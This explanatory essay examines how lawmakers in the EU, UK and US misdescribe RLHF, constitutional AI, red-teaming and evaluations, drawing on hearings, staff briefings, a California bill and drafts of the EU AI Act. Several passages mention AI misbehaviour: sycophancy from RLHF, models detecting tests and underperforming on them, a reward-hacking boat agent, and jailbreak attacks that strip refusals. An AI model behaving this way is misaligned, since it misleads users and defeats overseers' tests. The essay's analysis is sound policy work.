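# How errors about AI alignment techniques enter laws and regulations

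## What are these techniques, and what counts as a legal error about them?

Legislators and officials in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States are writing rules for companies that build large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have borrowed terms from these companies, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), constitutions, red-teaming and evaluations. Engineers use each term for a fairly specific procedure or document, but a drafter may use it more loosely or credit it with results that no engineer would vouch for. Some of these errors are harmless. Others could release a company from a duty that the legislature meant to impose, or create a duty that nobody can perform. Distinguishing the harmless errors from the serious ones takes some knowledge of how the techniques work.

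### How a developer makes a chatbot

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments requested after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

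The resulting model, called a base model, contains a great deal of information but answers questions badly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows one continuing the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model with further training names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

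Developers call that further training post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good sample answers. RLHF comes next. It uses human preferences because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

So people compare alternative answers to the same prompt. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, give the case of raters who put A above C, and C above B and D, which tie; the developer splits the ranking into pairs such as "A over D". The pairs train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*. In the standard version the scores must fit this formula:

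P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to choose either answer, and a lead of two points means that they would choose A about 88 per cent of the time. The language model then generates new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so optimising too hard for its score trains the language model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

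People judge samples during training but do not check what the finished model tells the public. They also reward only what they approve of, and Bengio and colleagues call approval a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour. For example, models trained with RLHF sometimes flatter the user, which researchers call sycophancy.

Training methods have changed since ChatGPT made RLHF famous. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the model directly on the preference pairs, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces people's preferences with an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. Lambert remarks that RLHF drew much of the interest in post-training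 in early 2023 and is now just one part of post-training, though people still use the name loosely for several related methods.

### Constitutional AI, constitutions and system prompts

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced constitutional AI in 2022 as a method that needs fewer human labels. Lambert describes two stages. In the first, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a written principle (such as "Is the answer encouraging violence?") and rewrites it, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rewrites. In the second, a model reads pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human comparisons, and the rest of the procedure is the same as in RLHF. The two methods therefore differ mainly in whether people or a model compare the answers. A bill that said only one of them uses reinforcement learning would be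 wrong.

The written principles are the constitution, and Anthropic now uses that document well beyond the original method. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier list of standalone principles with a long text that explains the reasons behind them. The company uses the text at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to generate example conversations and rankings for training later models. The name misleadingly suggests a legal text, but Anthropic does not intend a "rigid legal document", although the constitution does contain a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic also warns readers to expect a gap between the document and what the model does. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. Such documents are good evidence of what a company wants but weak evidence of what its model will do. Lambert considers the great unknown about them to be how much effort a developer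 puts into making the model follow them.

A system prompt, by contrast, is text that a developer or business customer places before a conversation each time the model runs, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The difference became public when a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its own values. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new constitution* that the text was not in the system prompt and appeared to come from training, which Anthropic soon confirmed. The constitution Anthropic then released is more than 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, over ten times the length of the model's published system prompt. Anyone who controls a system prompt can rewrite it in a minute, but changing a constitution's effect on a model takes further training.

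### Why training hides a capability more often than it removes one

RLHF and constitutional AI change which answers a model is likely to give. They don't specifically target the underlying knowledge, most of which the model acquired in pretraining. Spelda and Stritecky therefore class RLHF as a way of adapting a model to a task. They argue that treating it as a safety guarantee would require believing that training on people's comparisons of answers can remove every unsafe capability of the base model. Raters are inconsistent, reward models generalise wrongly, and no set of prompts covers every harmful thing a general model can do.

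Experiments support the view that alignment training leaves a model's harmful abilities in place. Spelda and Stritecky cite work in which further training on fewer than 100 examples broke a model's alignment and restored its harmful capabilities. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer comparison in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, though they ran it for another purpose. They put 520 harmful requests to two of Meta's chat models under two attacks. One attack appends a computer-generated string of characters to the request, and a human annotator judged that it succeeded 4.2 and 5.0 per cent of the time. The other deletes the model's internal signal associated with refusing. All eight automatic judges scored that attack higher, by 58 to 91 percentage points. If training had erased the underlying abilities, a model that no longer refused would have had little harmful help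 to give. This evidence is limited because both models are small and old, and no person labelled the answers from the second attack. The requests also included fake news as well as bombs, so a "success" need not show a dangerous skill.

Developers can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by filtering the pretraining data, or to remove it afterwards with "unlearning" algorithms. Bengio and colleagues list both methods separately from RLHF, and report that current unlearning often fails to hold. Post-training can also add abilities as well as restrain them. Lambert holds that the base model sets most of a system's potential, but he limits that view to lighter post-training, because heavy reinforcement learning on mathematics and similar tasks now adds a good deal of ability. It is therefore wrong to say that alignment training makes a model incapable of harm, or that training after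 the base model changes only the style of its answers.

### Red-teaming and evaluation

In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and search for ways to make a system fail or do harm. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. American strategists used the same colours in the Cold War, and the National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s. In those settings a red team could question the whole plan. AI red-teaming, they complain, has narrowed to finding flaws in an existing model, and the field has no agreement on scope, structure or criteria. Practitioners still do not share a definition of the term, although a 2023 US executive order gave it a legal one.

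Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. Twenty saw red teaming as open-ended exploration, in which a good team covers a large and varied part of an endless space of possible prompts. The other two, who had backgrounds in language processing, saw it as detecting inappropriate content, with right and wrong labels fixed beforehand. The difference matters because only the second kind of work can be finished. Biologists, soldiers and content moderators also use the term "red teaming", but all 22 interviewees had computer science backgrounds and fifteen were doctoral students, so the sample probably understates the disagreement.

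An evaluation is a structured measurement of a model. Bengio and colleagues define the term broadly to include tests of performance, capability, vulnerability and likely impact, before or after release. Their glossary defines an audit as a formal review against standards or procedures, and it may involve no testing of the model.

Red-teaming is good at finding faults but does not reliably measure how common they are. One working attack proves that a fault exists, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that there are none, since the team may have lacked time, access or imagination. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that red-teaming finds vulnerabilities effectively but sometimes misses them. Measuring a rate requires a fixed set of prompts and a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations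 Can and Cannot Prove* that even a benchmark built this way would miss rare catastrophes at any practical size.

The scoring rule is itself a weak point. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. When the team ran its eight automatic judges on the same answers to the character-string attack, the reported success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. The older model looked more vulnerable under one judge and less vulnerable under another, while the human labels showed hardly any difference. A statute that set a maximum "attack success rate" without naming the judge would let the developer choose one.

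*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) also points out that red-team exercises stop once the model produces harmful text, and that reports on them seldom compare that text with what a determined person could find by ordinary web search. The exercises therefore don't measure how much the model adds to anyone's ability to do harm.

Evaluations can also be divided into capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and propensity evaluations, which measure what it tends to do. A model that could write working malware but nearly always declines has a high capability for this but a low propensity to do it. A regulator who saw only the refusals would underestimate what a thief could do with the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a propensity. They add that models have become better at telling tests from real use, which undermines propensity results, and that a model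 may perform below its ability when tested, which undermines capability results.

Finally, testing does not change the model. Developers repair the flaws that red teams find, typically by training the model further on the successful attacks. Spelda and Stritecky describe testing and repair as alternating in a cycle that a developer may repeat before and after release. But they are separate steps, and a company can pay for testing without making the repairs.

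### Five kinds of error

Legal texts can go wrong about all this in at least five ways. The clauses in the table are inventions.

| Error | Invented clause | What is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misdescription | "RLHF" means a process in which people approve each answer before the user sees it. | The clause gives a false account of how the technique works. People compare samples during training. |
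| Conflation | "Red-teaming" means training a model to refuse harmful requests. | The clause treats two different techniques, a test and a change to the model, as one. Treating a technique as identical with its goal is the same error. |
| Over-reading | A model that has passed red-teaming is incapable of assisting an attack. | The clause takes a result as proof of more than it can show. |
| A definition overtaken by technique | "Preference training" means fitting a reward model to human comparisons and optimising a model against it. | The clause fitted common practice in 2022. It leaves out DPO, which has no reward model. |
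| A technical term left undefined | The developer shall conduct red-teaming before release. | Specialists disagree about what the term covers, and the clause does not choose. |

The overtaken definition differs from the other errors in the table because its drafter may have made no mistake when writing it. It is included because it affects a developer in the same way as the others.

Deliberately broad wording does not count as an error, and legislators often choose it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay that compares judging with the training of models, cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who held that rules for the future are hard to write because lawmakers do not know what facts will arise and have not settled what they would want if they did. General wording leaves later decision-makers to work out the meaning case by case. A clause such as "the developer shall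 take appropriate measures, having regard to the state of the art, to reduce harmful outputs" names no technique, so it cannot describe one wrongly or go out of date when a technique does. Legislators may also group techniques deliberately. A definition that puts RLHF and DPO together as "training on preferences" does not conflate them if the law has reason to treat them alike.

Deliberate breadth can be hard to distinguish from an undefined term because both are vague. It helps to ask whether the text gives somebody the job of filling the gap, such as a regulator, a standards body or a code of practice, and whether all the plausible readings would serve the purpose of the clause. "Appropriate measures" looks like a choice if a regulator is to issue guidance. "Red-teaming" on its own looks more like an oversight, because it could mean months of expert attack or an afternoon of trying offensive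 prompts from a list. Ignorance is also a realistic explanation. When Caputo searched the legal database Westlaw for "Constitutional AI" in April 2024, the search returned three results, all from one journal's symposium.

### Did the error matter?

An error can sit in a statute for years and affect nobody. Three questions sort the cases.

1. *Is it in the operative text?* That is the part of a law that creates duties, rights or penalties. Recitals, findings and summaries may colour how a court reads a duty, but they seldom oblige anyone by themselves.
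2. *Would accurate wording have imposed a different duty?* The way to find out is to rewrite the clause correctly and look for a developer who would satisfy one version and breach the other. If no such developer exists, the mistake is cosmetic.
3. *Do dated papers show that drafters relied on it?* Successive drafts, amendments, briefings and hearing transcripts make up the drafting history. A briefing that contains the error and predates the clause is some evidence. Resemblance alone is weak, because both texts may have copied a third.

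Suppose a bill provides: "The developer shall ensure alignment by RLHF or red-teaming." The "or" conflates a way of changing a model with a way of testing it. "Ensure" overstates what both can do, since neither can guarantee how a model will behave. The clause defines none of its three technical terms. It names RLHF as the only training method, so a developer who uses DPO or constitutional AI can't be sure whether it complies. Misdescription is the only error missing, because the clause doesn't explain how either technique works.

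Because the provision uses "shall", the error is in the operative text. If the error appeared only in a recital, as a remark that developers commonly ensure alignment by these means, a reader could disregard it unless an article later relied on it.

An accurate version might read: "The developer shall train the model to reduce harmful outputs, shall search for those that remain, and shall correct the serious faults it finds." Suppose a company hires a red team, receives a list of forty working attacks and releases the model unchanged. It could argue that it complied with the original clause, because it used one of the two permitted methods, but it has plainly breached the rewritten one. A court might instead hold that "ensure alignment" is the real duty and the methods are only means to it, in which case the company loses under both versions. The wording would still matter, because the original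 would then require a guarantee that no developer can give, and the rewritten clause does not.

The papers might show any of several origins for the clause's wording. Perhaps a committee briefing from early March stated that red-teaming "aligns" models, and an amendment a week later added "or red-teaming" and cited the briefing. In that case the technical mistake produced the legal one. Perhaps a trade association asked for the "or" so that its members could choose the cheaper option. Then lobbying explains the text, and the drafters may have understood the techniques well. Or perhaps one chamber wanted training, the other wanted testing, and the negotiators joined the two with "or". The company with the forty attacks has the same defence in all three cases, even if the papers have been lost.

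## What were lawmakers told about these techniques?

Few legislators have trained a model or tried to break one. They learn about RLHF, constitutions and red-teaming from witnesses, their own staff and the companies they intend to regulate, and since 2023 some have also asked a chatbot. The checks on these sources vary. The US Senate Judiciary Committee customarily puts its witnesses under oath, which deters lying but doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Committee staff footnote their background papers, but no technical reviewer has to approve the papers before legislators read them. Bills get a closer reading because their opponents look for faults.

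### Two Senate hearings in 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard evidence about AI on 16 May and 25 July 2023. Hendrix (2023) published *Transcript*, a record of the first hearing, the same day and advised readers to check quotations against the video. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the academic Gary Marcus testified at that hearing. The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened it with a recording of an imitation of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. In July he recalled that the recording had frightened many people. A witness at the July hearing repeated Altman's warning that the technology could go "terribly wrong".

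The July hearing covered techniques in more detail. Its official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The witnesses were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The table classifies their main statements about training and testing.

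| Witness | Statement | Class | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | Constitutional AI trains a model to behave according to explicit principles, which it may still not follow. | Accurate | He gave the aim and the limit. |
| Amodei | The constitution "tells the model" not to generate misinformation. | Simplified | The developer uses the principles in training. The model does not receive them as an order with each question. |
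| Amodei | One copy of a model can help to train another, which reduces human labour without eliminating it. | Accurate | The model's judgements replace part of the human feedback. |
| Amodei | Anthropic does not train on publicly available information. | Wrong | Claude, like other chatbots, learned from large amounts of public text. |
| Amodei | Developers cannot easily find all of a model's bad behaviour before wide release. | Accurate | A failed search is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. |
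| Bengio | Current methods are not demonstrably safe. | Accurate | Nobody could prove how a large model would behave. |
| Bengio | People can cheaply retrain a published model for a bad purpose, such as trolling. | Accurate | Later experiments removed a model's safeguards with very few examples. |
| Russell | Language models learn to imitate people, and nobody knows what their objectives are. | Simplified | This describes pretraining. RLHF then optimises for a known score, though the goals that result remain uncertain. |

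Amodei made the incorrect statement in an answer about privacy. He had just explained that the constitution discourages Claude from producing personal information, so he may have meant that Anthropic avoids private data. Senator Josh Hawley, who was questioning him, did not challenge it.

Hawley was more interested in the constitution. He was not sure what it meant to tell a model not to produce misinformation, and asked whether Anthropic also told it not to help huge companies make a profit. Amodei described a training loop in which the model considers whether its response fits the principles, and repeated that the results were imperfect. Hawley answered that what counts as ethical is "in the eye of the beholder" and depends on who controls the technology. His objection did not rely on the technical details, but it identified a real weakness, which is that Constitutional AI can push a model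 towards a set of principles but does not help people choose them.

Human labour in training came up as a question about wages. Hawley entered into the record a *Wall Street Journal* article about contractors in Kenya who had screened out descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for ChatGPT, for average pay of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. Amodei presented constitutional AI as a way to reduce the need for this labour. The exchange blurred the difference between workers who label abusive text so that a developer can filter it and raters who compare a chatbot's answers. A rule about one group might not cover the other.

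Amodei recommended that new models, like cars and aeroplanes, should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release. But he also told the senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and that regulation would be a rubber stamp without better measurement, so he asked Congress to fund research on measurement. A drafter could easily adopt the testing requirement and leave out the measurement research, and the resulting clause would treat a pass as proof of safety.

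Russell proposed a harsher penalty. The government would recall any system that broke certain rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons, until the company could demonstrate that it would never do so again. No developer of a large language model could show that with the methods of 2023. In a statute, this requirement would look as if its author had overestimated what testing can prove, but Russell understood the methods very well. He wanted companies that could not explain their systems to have to redesign them or go out of business.

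The hearing record is weak evidence that the testimony influenced later bills. Blumenthal said that he wanted to use the hearing "to write real laws", and he listed a regime of independent testing and auditing that resembles what Amodei recommended. But he listed it in his opening remarks, before any witness had spoken. He had read the witnesses' written statements by then, but he also credited earlier hearings and the White House's agreement with seven AI companies the previous week. The senators also did not probe everything they heard. When Bengio said that, by his own calculations, the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100", Blumenthal thanked him and turned to Russell.

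### What California's legislators read

Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote a 36-page primer, *Understanding AI* (2024), for a hearing on 27 February 2024. Its technical explanations rely heavily on company web pages. The staff cited IBM on machine learning, Amazon on deep learning and OpenAI on how ChatGPT learns.

The staff explained reinforcement learning by describing how to train a dog to sit, stay and come. An untrained dog almost never performs the whole sequence and earns the treat, so the trainer has to reward sitting first, then sitting and staying, and finally all three. This is a fair account of reinforcement learning when the trainer knows the right behaviour in advance. Developers use RLHF because they can't specify a good answer in advance. The staff mentioned ChatGPT throughout the paper but did not explain RLHF.

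The staff did discuss what happens to a model after pretraining, which they compared to nurture. They wrote that the data used at that stage determine whether the tool becomes helpful or harmful, and gave the example of a single model that could become either a medical assistant or a generator of hateful memes. But the footnotes point to two different models. The medical one was a version of Meta's LLaMA, and the article on the hateful one dates from June 2022, months before Meta released LLaMA. The comparison to nurture is a more serious problem, because pretraining gives a base model most of its abilities, including harmful ones. A drafter who took the staff literally might put the safety duties on companies that adapt models and leave the original developer with few.

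The staff also wrote, incorrectly, that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E used a generative adversarial network, which trains one program to make images and a second to spot fakes. They added that the second program could serve as detection software. The versions of DALL-E available by 2024 used diffusion, which starts from random noise and has no built-in detector. Anyone who believed the paper might assume that OpenAI already had a detector to hand over and write a legal duty based on that assumption. Elsewhere, though, the staff warned that detection was an arms race with no single solution.

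Lawmakers also received good advice based on a wrong premise. Staff wrote that nobody could remove data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, and suggested that legislators therefore consider bills targeting the data before training begins. Unlearning algorithms do exist, but their effects often don't last. A law that depended on them would be fragile, so the suggestion was still sensible.

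The committee returned to the subject on 27 May 2025 with a hearing on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The background paper, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), is better informed than the staff's 2024 account, which said that even the most advanced systems could not go beyond their training data. Fifteen months later, the staff wrote that the latest models could do some research tasks at the level of a graduate student.

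The staff now presented reinforcement learning as a danger. They described an experiment in which Amodei trained a program to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to drive in circles in a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. The staff correctly used this example to show that a reward can differ from what its designer wants. But they did not add that developers also use reinforcement learning to make chatbots safer, so readers of the two papers could come away associating it only with training dogs and losing control of machines.

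The paper's section on red-teaming correctly defined it as adversarial testing that tries to find and exploit weaknesses, and warned that it takes time and expertise and may still miss some. But the section ended by claiming that manual and automated red-teaming together can "ensure" that developers properly assess and mitigate risks before deployment. That claim is over-reading, and it is also conflation, because testing for weaknesses doesn't fix them. A drafter could cite the paper for either the correct account or the mistaken one, which appear two paragraphs apart.

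The staff were even less precise in their terms for outside checks. Under the heading of third-party assessments, they quoted a state working group's draft report, which said that one strength of third-party evaluation was that thousands of people were willing to take part. They then moved straight to support for independent audits, although having thousands of volunteers probe a model is closer to red-teaming than to a formal review against a standard. To show that business leaders favour audits, the staff cited a survey by the accountancy firm KPMG, whose title refers to AI in financial reporting.

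Company documents also reached legislators through this paper, and one of them was out of date. The staff used a September 2023 text to summarise Anthropic's policy of matching its precautions to a model's dangerous abilities. That text put Claude at the second level of risk and left the fourth undefined. Five days before the hearing, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter precautions of the third level. The staff reported the 2023 text accurately, but companies can revise such policies faster than a committee can update its briefing.

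### A bill under closer inspection

Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, would have allowed the state's attorney general to designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, its developer would have had a defence against almost any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the bill, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), records that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

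The analysts noticed that the bill did not make clear what these bodies were to certify. Under one provision, they were to certify that developers exercised "heightened care" and complied with best practice, but the legal defence depended on whether the model or application was certified. A company with excellent procedures can still produce a dangerous model. Such a company might have passed if the bodies audited its conduct but failed if they evaluated its model. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, complained that several other terms lacked objective criteria.

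McNerney agreed to amendments before the hearing on 29 April. Under the amendments, the bodies would certify specific models and applications, not people or companies. Certification would give the developer only a presumption of due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. In this case, the papers show that staff identified in writing the bill's confusion about what was being checked, and that McNerney agreed to correct it.

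The California Senate Judiciary Committee staff did not catch every technical error. The bill defined a "security vendor" as a firm that evaluates a model through processes including "red teaming, risk detection, and risk mitigation", and the staff reproduced this definition without comment. Mitigation changes a model, so it cannot be a way of evaluating it. Under this definition, a vendor might have repaired a model and counted the repair as part of its assessment. The staff also argued that no certificate could anticipate every risk from systems that "evolve through ongoing learning", but a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed between the developer's updates. Their conclusion still holds, because people keep finding new uses for a fixed model, but the mistake suggests that legal analysts are better at spotting an ambiguous duty than a technical error.

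### Europe's assessment came before the chatbots

The European Commission published its impact assessment for the AI Act in April 2021, together with the proposed law. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which formally reviews such documents, gave the first version a negative opinion and approved a revised one. But the board could only judge the proposal it was given, and ChatGPT was released nineteen months after that proposal was published.

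The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems largely by their intended purpose, such as ranking job applicants. A provider can test such a system by measuring how often its rankings are wrong and for whom. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out in 2025 that these models often have no clearly defined intended use, which makes it hard to anticipate misuse. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models until the EU's legislators added them during the negotiations, so the original assessment could not estimate what adversarial testing of these models would cost or how much it would reveal.

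The staff in California also overstated the European duty. They told legislators that tests under the Act must ensure that malicious actors cannot exploit the models, which no test can do. A legislator who wanted to follow Europe's example might have copied the error from their summary.

### Borrowed definitions

Legislators copy definitions from one another. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook of AI definitions for drafters funded by Fathom and others, draws on interviews and conversations with legislative staff. It reports "striking repetition" even between laws with quite different goals. Drafters reused definitions whole, altered them lightly or combined them, often without seeing the assumptions that came with them. The handbook gives no count of how often this happened, but one case can be traced through the documents from California.

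In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee found this definition, almost word for word, in a US federal statute, but could find no legislative history to explain it. The House committee that received the original bill in 2020 never held a hearing on it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and several bills in Congress then used the federal definition.

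After ChatGPT appeared, the OECD revised its definition of an AI system to cover systems that generate content and pursue "explicit or implicit objectives". The EU adopted a similar definition, and California added another to its code in 2024 to define "artificial intelligence". SB 813 uses nearly the same words to define an "AI model". But a model is only one part of a system. A chatbot service, for example, has a system prompt, filters and a website as well as the model's weights. The change probably made no difference in SB 813, because the bill let the same bodies certify both models and applications. In a bill that put duties only on model developers, however, the same definition could also cover a company that had only built a service on someone else's model.

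Copying a definition can be deliberate and useful. The committee's staff recommended consistency with other bodies of law because courts often interpret a term by looking at its use elsewhere. They also quoted the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, as saying that a definition should be wide enough to still apply as AI changes but narrow enough to show whom the law affects. The service wrote that in 2021, when the question was mainly what counted as AI, but it applies equally to a definition of red-teaming or of training on preferences.

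Federal drafters now have more reason to get the definition right. For forty years, US courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, under which they accepted the responsible agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and the agency's view can persuade them but doesn't bind them. If Congress required "red-teaming" without defining it, an agency under *Chevron* could have read the term to mean weeks of attacks by experts, and a court would probably have accepted that. Now a company that spent an afternoon running through a list of prompts can ask a judge to rule that this was red-teaming too.

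Adams and colleagues overstate the ruling's effect when they write that legislators can no longer pass this responsibility to agencies. Congress can still delegate expressly, for instance by requiring "red-teaming, as the Secretary shall define by regulation". A court would then ask whether the Secretary had stayed within the power Congress granted. But Congress can no longer rely on a statute's silence to delegate that responsibility. The ruling concerns federal courts and federal agencies, so a California court reading a California statute follows the state's own rules on deference.

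### Drafting with a chatbot

Legislators have begun using AI to help write legislation. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a resolution on AI that ChatGPT had written. In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue describes how the practice has spread since. Virginia's then governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies to find regulations they could cut. Vulcan's product can also propose statutory text with citations. FiscalNote, which sells a similar service, says it has clients in all three branches of the federal government. McQue found no rule that limits the use of AI to write laws.

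Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House of Representatives, gave the most detailed account of how this works. She has no office or paid staff, and she uses language models to summarise bills, compare other states' laws and suggest changes to her drafts. Another person reviews what the models produce. One search with a model turned up an information-practices law, which led her to consult the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and then to introduce a bill based on California's.

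Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that interns aged about twenty already write much legislation, that senior staff vet their drafts, and that AI might improve on some of them. He worried about conformity, because the models learned from existing laws and tend to reproduce past practice. For technical definitions, that could mean more of the copying that Adams and colleagues describe, with the source harder to trace. If a legislator asks a chatbot to define red-teaming, it may well supply wording from an existing statute, including any mistake in it.

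Priestley raised the problem that legislators often want material to support a bill they have already decided on, and chatbots tend to agree with their users. RLHF can encourage this sycophancy. She also wondered whether an AI company's product would give candid answers about the dangers of AI, and was surprised when it gave her evidence of them.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested asking trained people and a language model to find the errors in the same draft, then comparing the results. That test would help only if somebody reviewed the draft. Staff in Vermont have told Priestley that lobbyists might use AI to write amendments and hand them directly to a committee's chair. The text could then become law without review by the legislature's own lawyers, although she knew of no case where this had happened.

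## How did the terms change between drafts of the EU AI Act?

The EU's legislators settled most of the Act's rules for general-purpose models in about ten weeks, between October and December 2023. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, pass EU laws together. They negotiate their differences in closed meetings called trilogues, in which the Commission also takes part. Spain chaired the Council under its rotating presidency in the second half of 2023, so Spanish officials circulated most of the compromise texts.

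The Presidency of the Council of the EU sent the member states' ambassadors three notes titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), dated 17 October, 24 November and 28 November. The next version, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), is dated 6 December, the day the last trilogue began. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) summarises Parliament's earlier position, and *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), by the law firm Akin, summarises a Presidency proposal of 7 November. The final law is *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*.

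| Date | Text | What providers would have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position, as summarised by Kutterer | Design, test and analyse every foundation model to reduce foreseeable risks, with independent experts involved |
| 17 October 2023 | Council of the EU note | Evaluate every foundation model and document internal red-teaming; submit the most capable models to vetted outside red-testers |
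| 7 November 2023 | Presidency proposal, as summarised by Akin | Face adversarial evaluations of high-impact models by internal or external red teams |
| 28 November 2023 | Council of the EU note | Evaluate every general-purpose model; describe any red-teaming and alignment training, with RLHF as the example |
| 6 December 2023 | *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* | Evaluate and adversarially test models with systemic risk only |
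| 13 June 2024 | The Act | Evaluate models with systemic risk, including by adversarial testing; describe the red-teaming, alignment and fine-tuning of those models |

Between October and late November, the Presidency replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" but kept the core of the definition, a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. In the Act that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024, Articles C and D of the drafts became Articles 53 and 55, and Annex XX became Annex XI. In 2026 they negotiated a package to streamline the Act that covered industrial AI, among other things, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*.

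### Vetted red-testers and trusted flaggers

In October the Presidency wanted outside testers to attack the most capable models before release and after each retraining. A new AI Office inside the Commission would vet independent experts and organisations for red-teaming skill and list them in a register. Providers would hire testers from the register and send the results to the Office. The Council of the EU note applied the same rule to general-purpose systems "at scale", which it tentatively defined as those with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users.

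The Presidency described this as building on the "trusted flaggers" of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. A trusted flagger is an organisation, such as a child-protection hotline, that a national regulator has recognised for its proven ability to spot illegal content. Platforms must deal with its reports before ordinary ones.

The two schemes vet outsiders in a similar way, with a public authority checking their expertise so that companies don't have to. The work the outsiders do is much less similar. A flagger reports something that has already been posted, and the law already defines what is illegal. A red-tester has to search through endless possible prompts and produce a fault before reporting it, and no statute defines what counts as a fault. The remedies differ too. A platform can solve the problem by deleting the post, but after a developer repairs one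 weakness in a model, a slightly different attack may still work.

The AI Office would also have found it harder to tell a good tester from a bad one. A regulator can check how many of a flagger's past reports were correct, and the DSA lets it suspend a flagger that is often wrong. The Office could have counted only the faults that a red-tester found, because nobody could have known how many the tester missed.

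The larger weakness in the October plan was probably that it let providers choose and hire their own testers from the register. A company that wants to release a model next month has a reason to pick a lenient tester, whereas a trusted flagger chooses its own targets and is independent of the platform. The DSA's vetted researchers, who have a right of access to platforms' data, are a closer model for independent testing. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, written two days after the final deal, Hacker (2023) wanted a similar system for checking companies' stress tests and benchmarks, and trusted flaggers for illegal outputs such as hate speech.

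The Presidency turned to flaggers because the DSA was the drafters' general template. Kutterer points out that the Act copies the DSA's structure, with light duties for everyone and heavier ones for the largest players, and the 45 million user figure is also the DSA's threshold for a very large platform. She sees a resemblance between content moderation and the guardrails on a model, but notes that developers choose their training data, while platforms have little control over what users post.

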